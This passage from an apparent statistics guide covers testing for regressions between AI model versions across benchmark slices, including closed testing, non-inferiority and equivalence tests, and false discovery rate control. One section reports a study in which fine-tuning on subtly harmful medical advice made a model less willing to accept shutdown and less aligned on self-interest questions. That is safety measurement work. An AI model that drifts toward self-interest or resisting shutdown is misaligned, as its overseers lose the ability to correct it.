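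Choosing the group after seeing the data usually lowers the bound. In a regression of body mass on ten measurements of 22 men, a standard selection algorithm picked forearm, waist, height and thigh. Goeman and Solari could show that at least one of the four was relevant. If they had fixed these four as the hypotheses of interest in advance, they could have shown that at least two were.

The analyst can choose groups of slices after seeing the results, but not the slices themselves or the local test. Heller (2011), in another published discussion of Goeman and Solari's paper, warns that the bounds may be misleading if the analyst picks the local test by exploring the same data. The same problem arises if a developer defines a slice around the new version's failures after reading them. Heller suggests setting aside some of the data to explore, perhaps 100 subjects out of 500, and applying the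 method to the rest. A developer could set aside test items in the same way.

### Counting the data sets where one algorithm wins

Researchers in language processing had a version of this method before large language models became common. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) asked on how many data sets one algorithm beats another, and on which ones. At the time, many researchers just counted the data sets with p-values below 0.05.

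Their method for counting uses partial conjunction tests, which Benjamini and Heller introduced in 2008. For N data sets, the partial conjunction null hypothesis for u is that the first algorithm is better on fewer than u of them. If so, it is no better on at least N − u + 1 data sets. The test therefore sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and asks whether the others could all come from data sets without an improvement. Dror and colleagues use two versions:

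- Bonferroni: p = (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎
- Fisher: p = the probability that a chi-squared variable with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom is at least −2 × (ln p₍ᵤ₎ + … + ln p₍N₎)

The analyst tests u = 1, 2, 3, ... until a test does not reject. The last u for which the test rejects is a lower bound on the number of data sets where the first algorithm is better. Heller showed that this bound equals Goeman and Solari's bound for the full set of hypotheses. The bound is also valid for a smaller group fixed in advance, but it can be too high for a group chosen after seeing the results.

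The Bonferroni version multiplies the p-values by the same numbers as Holm's procedure, so its count always equals the number of data sets that Holm's procedure names. The Fisher version can give a higher count but does not say which data sets it includes. At α = 0.05, Dror and colleagues found:

| Task and algorithms | Data sets | p-values up to 0.05 | Bonferroni bound | Fisher bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
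| Parsing, Mate and SpaCy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Parsing, Mate and Redshift | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG | 23 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Sentiment, AE-SCL-SR and MSDA | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Word similarity, word2vec and GloVe | 12 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The comparison of two parsers, Mate and Redshift, shows how Fisher's version can exceed the simple count. Only two of the seven p-values are below 0.05, but the other five are between 0.08 and 0.17. Even the three largest, 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166, give a combined p-value of 0.045. So at most two of the seven types of text can lack an improvement, and the lower bound on the number that improved is five.

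Dror and colleagues recommend Fisher's version only for the parsing and tagging tasks, where the data sets are independent. In the sentiment task, three comparisons share each test set, and one of the word-similarity data sets is the union of two others. In a simulation of 100 data sets with no real differences, where 66 of the p-values came from two correlated groups, Fisher's version produced at least one false finding of improvement 23.4% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Bonferroni's. Dror and colleagues mention a version based on Simes' test as a more powerful alternative to Bonferroni's when the data sets are positively dependent.

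The more recent *Fisher Random Walk (2025)*, which infers preferences between language models, tests whether one model beats another in each of several domains. Like max-T, it uses the largest of the domain statistics, so it is better suited to identifying the domains where one model beats the other than to counting them.

### When does a difference show an improvement?

Dror and colleagues define their hypotheses as one algorithm being better than another, but they get the direction wrong in some of their conclusions. They list six languages on which MIMICK outperforms its rival, but its accuracy was lower on three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). MIMICK scored higher on only 13 of the 23 languages, so the data can't support a claim that it is better on at least 16. The same error occurs with one of the six word-similarity data sets.

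Rejecting the hypothesis of no difference in a two-sided test strictly shows only that a difference exists. For a single slice, the analyst can usually also report the direction without raising the error rate above α. If the new version is really better, the analyst would report it as worse only if the result fell in the wrong tail, which has a probability of at most α/2.

With several slices, the familywise guarantee doesn't automatically cover such directional errors. Suppose the new version is slightly better on law and unchanged on biology. The hypothesis for law is false, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors about it, yet the analyst might report that law got worse. A correct rejection for law also loosens the threshold for biology. As the true improvement on law grows, the risk of reporting the wrong direction for law falls and the risk of a false rejection for biology rises. With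 normal z-scores, the first risk falls fast enough to keep the total below α. Shaffer proved this in 1980 for Holm's procedure with independent statistics from a wide class of distributions. Shaffer also gave a counterexample with the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the risk of a wrong direction falls too slowly.

*Stepwise Multiple Test Procedures and Control of Directional Errors* (Finner, 1999) extended the proof to a large class of closed tests, including the procedures of Hochberg and Hommel. The test statistics must be independent, and moving one further from zero must never remove a rejection. The result covers exponential families, which include the normal and the binomial, so it applies to McNemar's exact test on slices that share no items. In the earlier example of law, biology and history, the analyst can therefore say that all three slices improved. Without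 the independence assumption, the safe method is Holm's procedure on all six one-sided hypotheses, which does not support the claim that history improved.

The theory is much less complete for three or more models. Finner found almost no results on directional errors when stepwise procedures compare all pairs, apart from special cases such as three means with normal data.

### Counting improvements and regressions together

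Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, give separate lower bounds for the numbers of improved and worsened slices. Their method, directional closed testing, has three steps:

1. For each slice, calculate the two one-sided p-values, for an improvement and for a regression. Keep the smaller one and its direction.
2. Double this p-value, because the data determined which direction to test.
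3. Run closed testing on the doubled p-values. The true-discovery bound for the slices that point upwards is a lower bound on the number of improvements, and the bound for those that point downwards is a lower bound on the number of regressions.

Both bounds hold together with confidence 1 − α, for all the slices and for any group within them. Doubling a one-sided p-value works if, when its null hypothesis is true and the p-value is at most 0.5, it is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 or tends to be higher. The slices must also be independent, so the method suits MMLU subjects much better than translations of the same problems.

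One of Heller and Solari's examples is a medical treatment tested in several subgroups of patients. If both bounds are above zero, the treatment helps at least one subgroup and harms at least one other. This matters to doctors even if the data cannot identify every such subgroup. An average over all patients could hide these opposite effects, just as a model's overall score can hide a regression in one language.

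The tagging results of Dror and colleagues can serve as a worked case. None of the 23 p-values exceeds 0.5, which suggests that they are one-sided p-values for whichever direction the data favoured. Doubling them and taking the directions from the accuracy scores gives these results with Fisher local tests:

| Claim about MIMICK and CHAR→TAG | Lower bound | Languages that Holm's procedure names |
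|---|---|---|
| MIMICK is better | 3 | Hungarian, Chinese, Czech |
| MIMICK is worse | 4 | Tamil, Basque, Indonesian |
| The two differ | 9 | All six |

The bound for either kind of difference is 9 instead of the published 16. It is higher than 3 + 4 because each bound covers the worst case in its own group, and the two worst cases can't both occur. If the published p-values were already two-sided, the bounds would be 6, 7 and 16. Either way, neither model is better on every language.

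The parsing result also depends on the direction of the test. Dror and colleagues picked Mate because it performed best on most of these same data sets, and their bootstrap gives one-sided p-values. Doubling the p-values for Mate and Redshift to allow for this choice lowers the Fisher bound from five to one. A one-sided bound is valid only if the analyst fixes the direction before seeing the scores.

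Developers who need less information about regressions can use a looser threshold. If the two possible claims about each slice are "improved" and "did not improve", where the second includes no change, the corresponding null hypotheses are exact opposites, so exactly one is true. With 57 slices, 57 of the 114 hypotheses are therefore true, and the Bonferroni threshold for each one-sided p-value can be 0.05/57 instead of 0.05/114, under any dependence between the slices. A slice with 18 discordant items then needs a split of only 16 to 2 to count as improved, instead of 17 to 1.

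Heller and Solari also use the partitioning principle to derive true-discovery bounds for this pair of claims. These bounds are never lower than those from directional closed testing. Heller and Solari prefer this approach unless the analyst specifically needs to show that some slices got worse. They cite Tukey's view that two effects always differ in some decimal place. If he is right, a slice that did not improve must have got worse, and the analyst loses nothing by using the looser threshold.

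### Wording the result in a model report

Westfall recommends giving an adjusted p-value with each bound, so that readers can see how strong the evidence is. For the claim about slices 1 and 2 in the first example, the adjusted p-value is the larger of 0.03 and 0.045, the local p-values of the two groups that contain both slices. If the new version scored higher on both, and the slices are independent, a developer could write:

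> No single slice shows a significant change after correction, but the new version improved on at least one of slices 1 and 2 (adjusted p = 0.045).

For a release with a small improvement on most subjects, the statement might be:

> With 95% confidence, the new version improved on at least 20 of the 57 subjects. The data do not show which 20.

The developer should also name the local test, say whether the bound assumes independent slices, and publish all the p-values. Readers can then calculate bounds for the groups that interest them, such as the science subjects, and all these bounds hold simultaneously.

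A bound of 20 does not allow the developer to name the 20 subjects with the smallest p-values. Dror and colleagues give the same warning about the Fisher version of their count. In Goeman and Solari's regression example, closed testing identified seven minimal groups of body measurements that must each contain at least one relevant measurement. One consisted of waist alone, and the other six all included forearm. This does not show that forearm is relevant, because shoulder and thigh could account for all six groups without it.

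The bound of 20 is a minimum, and the number of subjects that improved may be far higher. It does not measure the size of the improvements or show that the other 37 subjects stayed the same. Closed testing can reject a hypothesis of no difference but cannot confirm one, so it can never rule out that every slice changed.

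## How can a report show that no slice got worse?

A true-discovery bound can show that some slices got worse, but a bound of zero does not show that none did. Developers often treat the absence of a significant regression as evidence that nothing got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol performed "comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" to its predecessor in six of eight categories of disallowed content. One of those six is extremism, where the score fell from 0.943 to 0.906.

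The extremism scores of all six models in the table match whole numbers out of 53, so the slice probably has 53 prompts and the fall is two of them. That is weak evidence of a regression, but the sample is too small to give strong evidence against one. Suppose the update had made the response unacceptable on 11% of such prompts and improved none. A sample of 53 would still show two or fewer losses about 6% of the time, so the result does not rule out an 11-point loss at the 5% level.

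On a separate evaluation for users under 18, OpenAI also found no significant differences, although the eating-disorder score rose from 0.635 to 0.808. The two-sided p-value would be the same if the two versions were swapped, so a fall from 0.808 to 0.635 would not have been significant either.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it more dangerous to read "not significant" as "no worse", because larger regressions can then miss significance. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI called the model "on par" with its predecessor because most regressions were not significant. The extremism score had fallen from 1.000 to 0.925, which would be four failures in 53 prompts. Since the old score was perfect, the two models can differ only on prompts that the new one fails. McNemar's exact test requires six such failures, a drop of 11 percentage points, to reach significance at the 0.05 level.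 With a Bonferroni correction for eight categories, it requires nine, a drop of 17 points.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a developer who releases a new version unless a corrected test detects too large a loss. One slice had lost 2.2 points when the developer tolerated 2, and any other slices had gained 8. With 512 items per slice, the developer released the model 92.7% of the time with one slice and 99.7% of the time with 32. Almost any test would miss a loss so close to the tolerance, but Zhang and colleagues also consider a 20-point loss with a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10. A developer using an uncorrected test would release that model 56% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 57 slices, the developer would release it 95% of the time, provided the test didn't detect too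 large a loss in any other slice.

### Testing against a margin

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. Before seeing the results, the developer declares a non-inferiority margin ε, the largest loss on a slice that is tolerable. If D is the true difference, new version minus old, the null hypothesis is D ≤ −ε. Rejecting it supports the claim that any loss is smaller than ε. For a reasonably large slice, the test statistic is

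z = (d̄ + ε) / SE,

and the test rejects at the 5% level if z is at least 1.645. This is the same as requiring the lower end of a 90% confidence interval to lie above −ε.

Suppose ten of a slice's 100 items are discordant and split evenly, so the observed difference is zero. The standard error is 3.2 points. With a 3-point margin, z is 0.94 and p is 0.17, so the analyst cannot claim non-inferiority. With the same discordant share and observed difference, the slice would need about 300 items to pass.

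McNemar's exact test does not apply to this null hypothesis, because under a 3-point loss the expected split of the discordant items depends on how many there are. The new version wins 35% of them if 10% of items are discordant, but 44% if 25% are. The z-test still needs a fair number of discordant items. If the two versions agree on every item, an exact calculation is simple. With a true loss of 3 points, the chance of no discordant items among n is at most 0.97ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at 99 items. With 53 prompts, perfect agreement could rule out only losses of 5.5 points or more.

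Zhang and colleagues use a more cautious test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at any sample size but allows for every item being discordant. With a 3-point margin, a slice with an observed difference of zero needs about 6,700 items to pass, instead of 300. They tried the test on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit. No new version passed in any of ten runs, including five in which further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. With 36 images, a digit's score would have had to rise by 38 points to pass, which is impossible when the old network already gets more than 90% right.

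The margin should depend on how much loss users can tolerate, not on how uncertain the test results are. If five releases in a row each lose just under 3 points on a slice, all five could pass their tests and leave the slice almost 15 points lower. Comparing each release with a fixed reference version prevents this.

### One claim about every slice

To claim that no slice lost as much as its margin, the developer runs a non-inferiority test on each slice at level α and makes the claim only if every test rejects. This is an intersection–union test, and it needs no correction for the number of slices.

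The proof is short. Suppose the claim is false. Then at least one slice has lost its margin or more. Pick one such slice. The developer can make the false claim only if every test rejects, including the test for that slice, and that test rejects with probability at most α. So

P(false claim) ≤ P(the test for that slice rejects) ≤ α.

The slices may depend on one another in any way. Familywise control protects against a false claim from any one of many tests, but here one false rejection is not enough to produce a false claim, because all the other tests must reject too. The FDA, the US drug regulator, uses the same reasoning in its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). When a drug must work on every one of several outcomes, each outcome is tested at level α without adjustment.

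In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, this rule released the harmful model 2.9% of the time with one slice and 2.6% with 32. Adding a Bonferroni correction lowered the 32-slice rate to 0.05%. But when all 32 slices had truly improved by 1 point, the uncorrected rule released the new version 24% of the time, while the corrected rule never released it in 20,000 trials.

A developer who tests several candidate models and releases any that passes needs to correct for the number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Without correction, at least one passed 97.5% of the time. Dividing α by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Alternatively, the developer can use separate data to choose one candidate and test only that one, which needs no correction.

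### The cost in test items

The joint claim can be hard to establish even without the correction. Suppose that two versions do not differ on any of 50 independent slices, and that each non-inferiority test has 95% power. The probability that all 50 tests reject is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. Each test would need 99.8% power for the joint claim to succeed 90% of the time.

If a share ψ of items is discordant and the versions do not differ, a slice needs about

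n = (1.645 + z)² × ψ / ε²

items, where z is 1.645 for 95% power and 2.86 for 99.8%. With 10% of items discordant and a 3-point margin, that is about 1,200 items per slice for 95% power and 2,300 for 99.8%. The 50 slices would need about 113,000 items altogether. MMLU, with about 246 items per subject, could support a joint claim with 90% probability only if the margin were about 9 points.

The claim requires far fewer items when the new version is really better. If it is 2 points better on every slice, its true scores lie 5 points above the limit instead of 3, and 800 items per slice are enough. A slice that has lost 1 point, which the margin permits, needs about 5,100 items.

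Zhang and colleagues found the following release rates when every slice had improved by 1 point and the tolerance was 2:

| Items per slice | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Positive dependence raises the release rate because the tests tend to pass or fail together. With 32 slices of 512 items, the rate rose from 24% to 63% when the slices shared half of their random variation, and to 96% when they shared all of it.

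Small agent benchmarks have the same problem. *Stateful CARS* (2026) set a margin of 0.10 in advance for the reward of a policy-constrained agent on 15 tasks. Four of six variants failed because their intervals were too wide for the margin, which the paper rightly treats as a lack of power, not as evidence of harm. Two variants of the same configuration moved the reward by 0.133 in opposite directions.

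### Claims about particular slices

A developer may prefer to list whichever slices are no worse. Each entry is a separate claim, so the list does need familywise control. If 20 of 50 independent slices have each lost exactly the margin, uncorrected tests will wrongly list at least one of them 64% of the time. Closed testing works as before, with non-inferiority hypotheses replacing hypotheses of no difference.

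The list is less demanding than the joint claim because a failure on one slice does not keep the others off it. In the example of 50 unchanged slices with 1,200 items each, Bonferroni would list 29 slices on average and Holm's procedure roughly 35, while the joint claim would succeed only 7.7% of the time. The developer could also name a few critical slices in advance and make a joint claim about only those. With eight slices and 95% power on each, that claim would succeed 66% of the time.

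*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of claim. It tested the effect of skills, reusable written instructions loaded into an AI agent's context. Three agents attempted 94 questions about financial documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks, without skills and with each of three skill libraries, for 18 comparisons in total. Across these comparisons, adding skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures. Five net changes were significant under McNemar's exact test. Three remained significant after Bonferroni correction, all of them improvements by one agent on the spreadsheet tasks.

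Tank and Nama argue that average scores hide the 324 losses. But they ran each task only once per condition, so some of the losses are probably noise. The net effect was positive in all 18 comparisons.

They did not test for non-inferiority, but their counts allow it. With a 3-point margin, chosen here only for illustration, the z-test rejects a loss of 3 points or more in all nine spreadsheet comparisons. The largest p-value is 0.045, from a comparison with 45 gains and 41 losses. An analyst who had fixed that margin beforehand could claim that no library lowered any of the three agents' scores by 3 points or more on these tasks, even though only four of the nine improvements were significant before correction. The same claim fails for the financial questions, where only four of the nine tests reject. One of those comparisons has 11 gains and 9 losses, but with only 94 questions, p is still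 0.14.

To report the comparisons individually, an analyst can use Holm's procedure, which rejects the null hypothesis for seven of the nine on spreadsheets. Hochberg's procedure rejects all nine, because it rejects every hypothesis when the largest p-value is below 0.05. It therefore supports the joint claim whenever the intersection–union test does, and it can still reject some of the hypotheses when that test fails. It requires Simes' test to be valid, which is plausible here because comparisons for the same agent share one run without skills and so tend to be positively correlated. Where Simes' test may not be valid, the analyst should choose between the joint claim and Holm's procedure in advance, because trying one and then the other could raise the error rate above α.

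Developers often want to claim that a release is better on something and no worse on the rest. *A Unified Approach to Simultaneous Testing of Superiority and Non-inferiority* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) derives a single adjusted significance level for testing both parts of such a claim across several outcomes in clinical trials.

### Bounding an undetected change

An equivalence test rules out large changes in both directions. The analyst tests separately, at the 5% level each, whether the loss and the gain are smaller than the margin ε, and claims equivalence only after rejecting both null hypotheses. This requires the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −ε and +ε.

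Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, set an equivalence margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before testing cheaper ways to run a model. Over 220 prompts, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit weights was equivalent to the original, but one with 3-bit weights was not. The 3-bit version lost 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics, so equivalence on average would not show equivalence on each type of task. With 40 prompts of one type, the observed difference would typically have to be within about 0.08 points of zero to show equivalence.

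Kaplan later adapted this method to detect disposition drift, a change in tendencies such as accepting shutdown or refusing harmful requests. The null comparison of each model with itself, described earlier, raised no concerns. A positive control then checked that the method could detect a real change, since otherwise a finding of no change could mean that the questions were insensitive. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, either all correct or all subtly harmful. On 30 questions about self-interest, each asked in six wordings, the harmful version gave the aligned answer 12 percentage points less often (95% interval 8 to 17).

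For comparisons with no detectable drift, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval:

| Comparison on self-interest | Change, in points | 90% interval | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 75% harmful and all-correct medical advice | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Qwen, all-correct medical advice and no fine-tuning | +1.1 | −1.4 to +3.7 | ±3.7 |
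| Llama, prudent financial and correct medical advice | −1.4 | −6.4 to +3.4 | ±6.4 |
| Llama, all-correct medical advice and no fine-tuning | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | ±8.6 |

The first and third changes are almost the same size, but only the first comparison rules out a 5-point loss. Non-inferiority depends only on the lower end of the interval, so the second comparison rules out any loss above 1.4 points even though its equivalence bound is 3.7 points.

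Kaplan compares these bounds with a band of ±5 points that was not fixed before the measurements. Readers who already have a margin in mind can still use the intervals. The first interval is somewhat too narrow because the two models ran on different servers and it leaves out variation between servers, which can reach about 3 points.

The Qwen results in the table also apply only with step-by-step reasoning switched on. With reasoning off, the version trained on 75% harmful advice gave the aligned answer 30 points less often than the one trained on correct advice. If users can switch reasoning off, a developer would need to test each slice in both settings, doubling the number of tests a joint claim has to cover.

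## Which comparisons should be corrected together, and is familywise control the right standard?

Every correction covers a family of hypotheses, and the developer decides what belongs to it. The family should contain every comparison whose result could have led to a claim, including those left out of the report. If a developer tests 57 subjects and reports the five with the smallest p-values, the family has 57 hypotheses. Correcting for only five would set the threshold at 0.01. If no subject had changed and the subjects were independent, at least one p-value would fall below that threshold 44% of the time.

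### Counting the comparisons

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) discusses a study of 2,000 people which found that attractive parents have more daughters. The share of girls was 52% for parents rated "very attractive" and 44% for everyone else (p = 0.015). But the survey rated attractiveness on a five-point scale, so the researcher could have split the scale at a different point or looked for a trend, and could have used any of three survey waves or their average. Gelman and colleagues count 20 plausible comparisons, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025.

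Developers face similar choices when they evaluate models. With four prompts and two reasoning settings, 57 subjects give 456 possible comparisons. The developer can keep the family at 57 by choosing one prompt and one setting before seeing any results.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the EU, calls preregistration best practice. It describes evaluators agreeing on the experiments, and even on draft reports of the results, before they start work on the model. For a comparison of model versions, the draft could be a table that gives the slices, α and the local test but leaves the p-values blank.

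Leaving slices out helps little, since doubling the family from 57 to 114 raises the smallest difference that survives correction by only about 6%. Splitting the family has a larger effect. If a developer divides the 57 subjects into four areas and corrects each area separately at 0.05, the chance of at least one false claim can reach 18.5% when the subjects are independent. That may be acceptable if four different teams each read only their own area, but not if one release note lists all the results.

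### Slices found by searching the data

A developer may not know in advance where a model fails. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a tool that searches for slices on which a model does badly. It starts with slices defined by one condition, such as country = Germany, and adds conditions to those it has not flagged. For each slice, it compares the model's average loss, a measure of error, with the average on all other examples. If the difference reaches a threshold, such as 0.4 standard deviations, the tool runs a significance test.

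The Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests, which isn't known in advance in a search like this. Slice Finder therefore uses α-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008. This procedure starts with a budget of error probability, uses some of it on each test and adds to it with each rejection. Slice Finder tests simple, large slices first and risks its whole budget on each test, on the assumption that the early candidates are the real problems.

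α-investing limits the marginal false discovery rate, roughly the expected number of false rejections divided by the expected number of all rejections. (Foster and Stine add a constant to the denominator. Chung and colleagues leave it out, but without it the ratio is always 1 when no slice is really worse.)

The guarantee requires valid p-values, and Slice Finder's screening undermines them. For a small slice of n examples, the test statistic is roughly the difference, measured in standard deviations, times √n. A slice of 30 examples that passes the 0.4 screen therefore has a statistic of at least 2.19 and a one-sided p-value of at most 0.014. Among 1,000 slices of this size with no real problem, about 14 would pass the screen by luck. The other 986 would never be tested, so they would use none of the procedure's error budget. With a starting budget of 0.05, all 14 would then pass the test.

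Chung and colleagues suggest using Slice Finder to compare two models by giving it the second model's loss minus the first's. But Slice Finder compares each slice with the rest of the data, so it could flag a slice that improved by 1 point if everything else improved by 5. To find regressions, a developer has to compare each slice's paired difference with zero.

Searches also tend to find tiny slices. In a census dataset of 30,000 people, one of Slice Finder's search methods ranked a group of seven and a group of five among its top five problems before any significance testing. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a similar later tool, sets a minimum slice size.

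The simplest valid approach is Heller's split into exploration and test data, which limits the family to the slices carried forward. If a search covers 10,000 candidate slices, a Bonferroni correction for all of them requires a difference of 4.6 standard errors. If the developer instead searches half the items and tests the best five slices on the other half, the required difference falls to 3.6 standard errors (computed from the full data), although the search must also find the slice. Holding back only a quarter of the items raises the requirement to 5.2, which is worse than correcting for all 10,000. The International Network suggests holding back 20–30% of items when evaluators tune prompts, but that is too little here.

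### Overall scores, areas and subjects

Reports often give an overall score, scores for broad areas and scores for single subjects. Gains and losses can cancel in the averages, as in these invented results:

| Slice | Items | Only new version right | Only old version right | Difference, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 200 | 18 | 2 | +8 | 0.0004 |
| Chemistry | 200 | 2 | 18 | −8 | 0.0004 |
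| Physical sciences | 400 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

The changes in both subjects would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 57 slices, yet the area score has not changed. "The average did not change" is therefore a weaker hypothesis than "no subject changed", which implies it but does not follow from it.

Any two of the three hypotheses in the table imply the third, so the two-step closed test for three models works here too. If the developer had used the area average for the overall test, the p-value would have been 1 and the procedure would have stopped there. A Bonferroni test of the two subjects gives p = 0.0008, so the developer can make claims about both.

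The constraint hardly matters in larger areas. An area with 12 subjects and their average has 13 hypotheses, and it is impossible for exactly 12 of them to be true. Shaffer's divisor after the first rejection is therefore 11 instead of Holm's 12, but the two divisors are equal at every later step.

A tree-ordered procedure makes more use of the nesting. In Meinshausen's 2008 method, the null hypothesis for each branch is that none of its subjects changed. The analyst tests a branch with k of the m subjects at level α × k/m, and tests its parts only after rejecting the branch's null hypothesis. With 57 subjects and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05 for the whole benchmark, 0.0167 for an area with 19 subjects and 0.00088 for one subject.

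This is a shortcut for a closed test. The local test for any group of subjects takes the largest branches that lie entirely inside the group and rejects if any of them passes its threshold. These branches do not overlap, so their levels add up to at most α, and the local test is valid under any dependence. If a subject and all the branches above it pass, then every group containing the subject has one of these passing branches as a largest branch, so the local tests reject all of those groups. As in the step from Bonferroni to Holm, dividing by the number of subjects in the group instead of by m can only add rejections.

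The tree uses the same threshold for each subject as Bonferroni, so its benefit is that it also allows claims about areas. However, an area test based on the average could block claims about physics and chemistry. Using Bonferroni tests for the branches avoids this, because a subject with a p-value of at most 0.05/57 automatically leads to rejection of the hypotheses for its area and the whole benchmark.

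### Fixed orders and unequal weights

In a fixed-sequence procedure, the developer lists the slices in order of importance before the evaluation, tests each at the full α and stops at the first failure. The corresponding local test for a group of slices uses only the p-value of the earliest slice in the group. If every slice in the group is unchanged, that slice is too, so the local test has an error rate of at most α. Closed testing then rejects a slice's hypothesis exactly when that slice and all the earlier ones have p-values of at most α.

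Suppose the developer tests coding, mathematics and law in that order, and the p-values are 0.028, 0.035 and 0.20. The fixed sequence supports claims about coding and mathematics. Holm's procedure supports none, because 0.028 exceeds 0.05/3. But if the p-values are 0.060, 0.035 and 0.008, the fixed sequence stops at coding, and the developer cannot report the strong result for law.

The fallback procedure, which Wiens and Dmitrienko proposed in 2005, protects against this by dividing α among the slices and passing a slice's share to the next one after each rejection. Suppose the shares are 0.03 for coding and 0.01 each for mathematics and law. In the first case, we can make the same two claims, since coding passes at 0.03 and mathematics is then tested at 0.04. In the second case, coding and mathematics fail, but law passes at its own 0.01.

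In the general form that Hartog and Lei describe, each group's local test is a weighted Bonferroni test. Every slice in the group gets a share of α, the shares add up to at most α, and the test rejects if any slice's p-value is within its share. Holm's procedure uses equal shares, and the fixed sequence gives the whole α to one slice. In the graphical approach of Bretz and colleagues (2009), the analyst draws arrows between hypotheses to show where each share goes after a rejection, and a simple stepwise algorithm replaces the full set of local tests. The analyst has to fix the order, shares and arrows before the results are known.

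### Familywise control or the false discovery rate?

A list with one false claim counts the same under familywise control as a list with ten. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less strict standard, the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of rejections that are false, with the share set to zero when there are no rejections.

Their procedure finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most jα/m, and rejects the j hypotheses with the smallest p-values. This is Simes' exploratory rule, which does not control the familywise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that it does control the FDR when the tests are independent, and later work extended the proof to some forms of positive dependence. For eight slices with invented p-values and α = 0.05, the two standards give:

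| Slice | p-value | Holm, adjusted | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.0125 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.072 | 0.0188 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.095 | 0.0250 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.112 | 0.0313 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.112 | 0.0375 | 0.045 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.0438 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.0500 | 0.62 |

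Holm's and Hommel's procedures each reject two hypotheses, while Benjamini–Hochberg rejects six. Hommel's lower bound on the number of true discoveries among the six slices is also two. The gap is often smaller on real data. In Gelman and colleagues' results from a programme for premature infants at eight sites, seven effects were significant without correction, six with FDR control and five with Bonferroni.

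For screening, the FDR is the better standard. Suppose the eight slices are possible regressions and engineers will rerun whichever ones the analysis flags. A false lead wastes some of their time, whereas Holm's procedure might leave four real regressions uninvestigated.

A release note is different, because readers take its claims one at a time. A customer who works in law reads the entry on law, and a low average share of errors across the list doesn't help them if that entry is false. The chance of at least one false entry can be high even when the FDR is low. Suppose 20 of 57 independent slices have changed enough for any test to detect, and the other 37 have not changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for a 21st rejection is then 0.05 × 21/57, or 0.018. The FDR is 3.2%, but the list contains at least one false claim about half the time.

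The 20 obvious changes make it easier for the doubtful ones to pass, and the guarantee applies only to the full list. If the developer publishes a shorter list of surprising results, most of those results could be false. Familywise control avoids this problem, because if the full list contains no false claim, neither does any part of it.

Familywise control also fits a rule that blocks a release if any slice shows a significant loss. If no slice got worse, the familywise error rate is the chance of blocking the release by mistake. A developer who fears missed regressions more than delays can raise α and still know that chance.

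Under arbitrary dependence, FDR control may offer no advantage. The standard method (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) divides every threshold by 2.7 for eight slices, the same correction that Simes' test needs in that case. In the table, it would reject only slice 1, while Holm's procedure, which also needs no assumption about dependence, would reject two slices.

### A closure principle for the false discovery rate

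An analyst normally must choose between familywise and FDR control before seeing the results. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) removes this restriction by extending closed testing to the FDR. It uses e-values, which average at most 1 under the null hypothesis and are large when the evidence of a difference is strong.

1. Calculate an e-value for each slice, and give each group A the average of its members' e-values, E_A.
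2. Accept a list R of slices only if, for every group A, the share of R that belongs to A is at most α × E_A.
3. Report the longest acceptable list.

The share in step 2 is the proportion of the list that would be false if A were exactly the set of unchanged slices. Let T be the true set of unchanged slices. The false share of any acceptable list is at most α × E_T, and the expected value of E_T is at most 1, so the FDR is at most α under any dependence between the slices. For 57 slices, a fast algorithm avoids checking every group.

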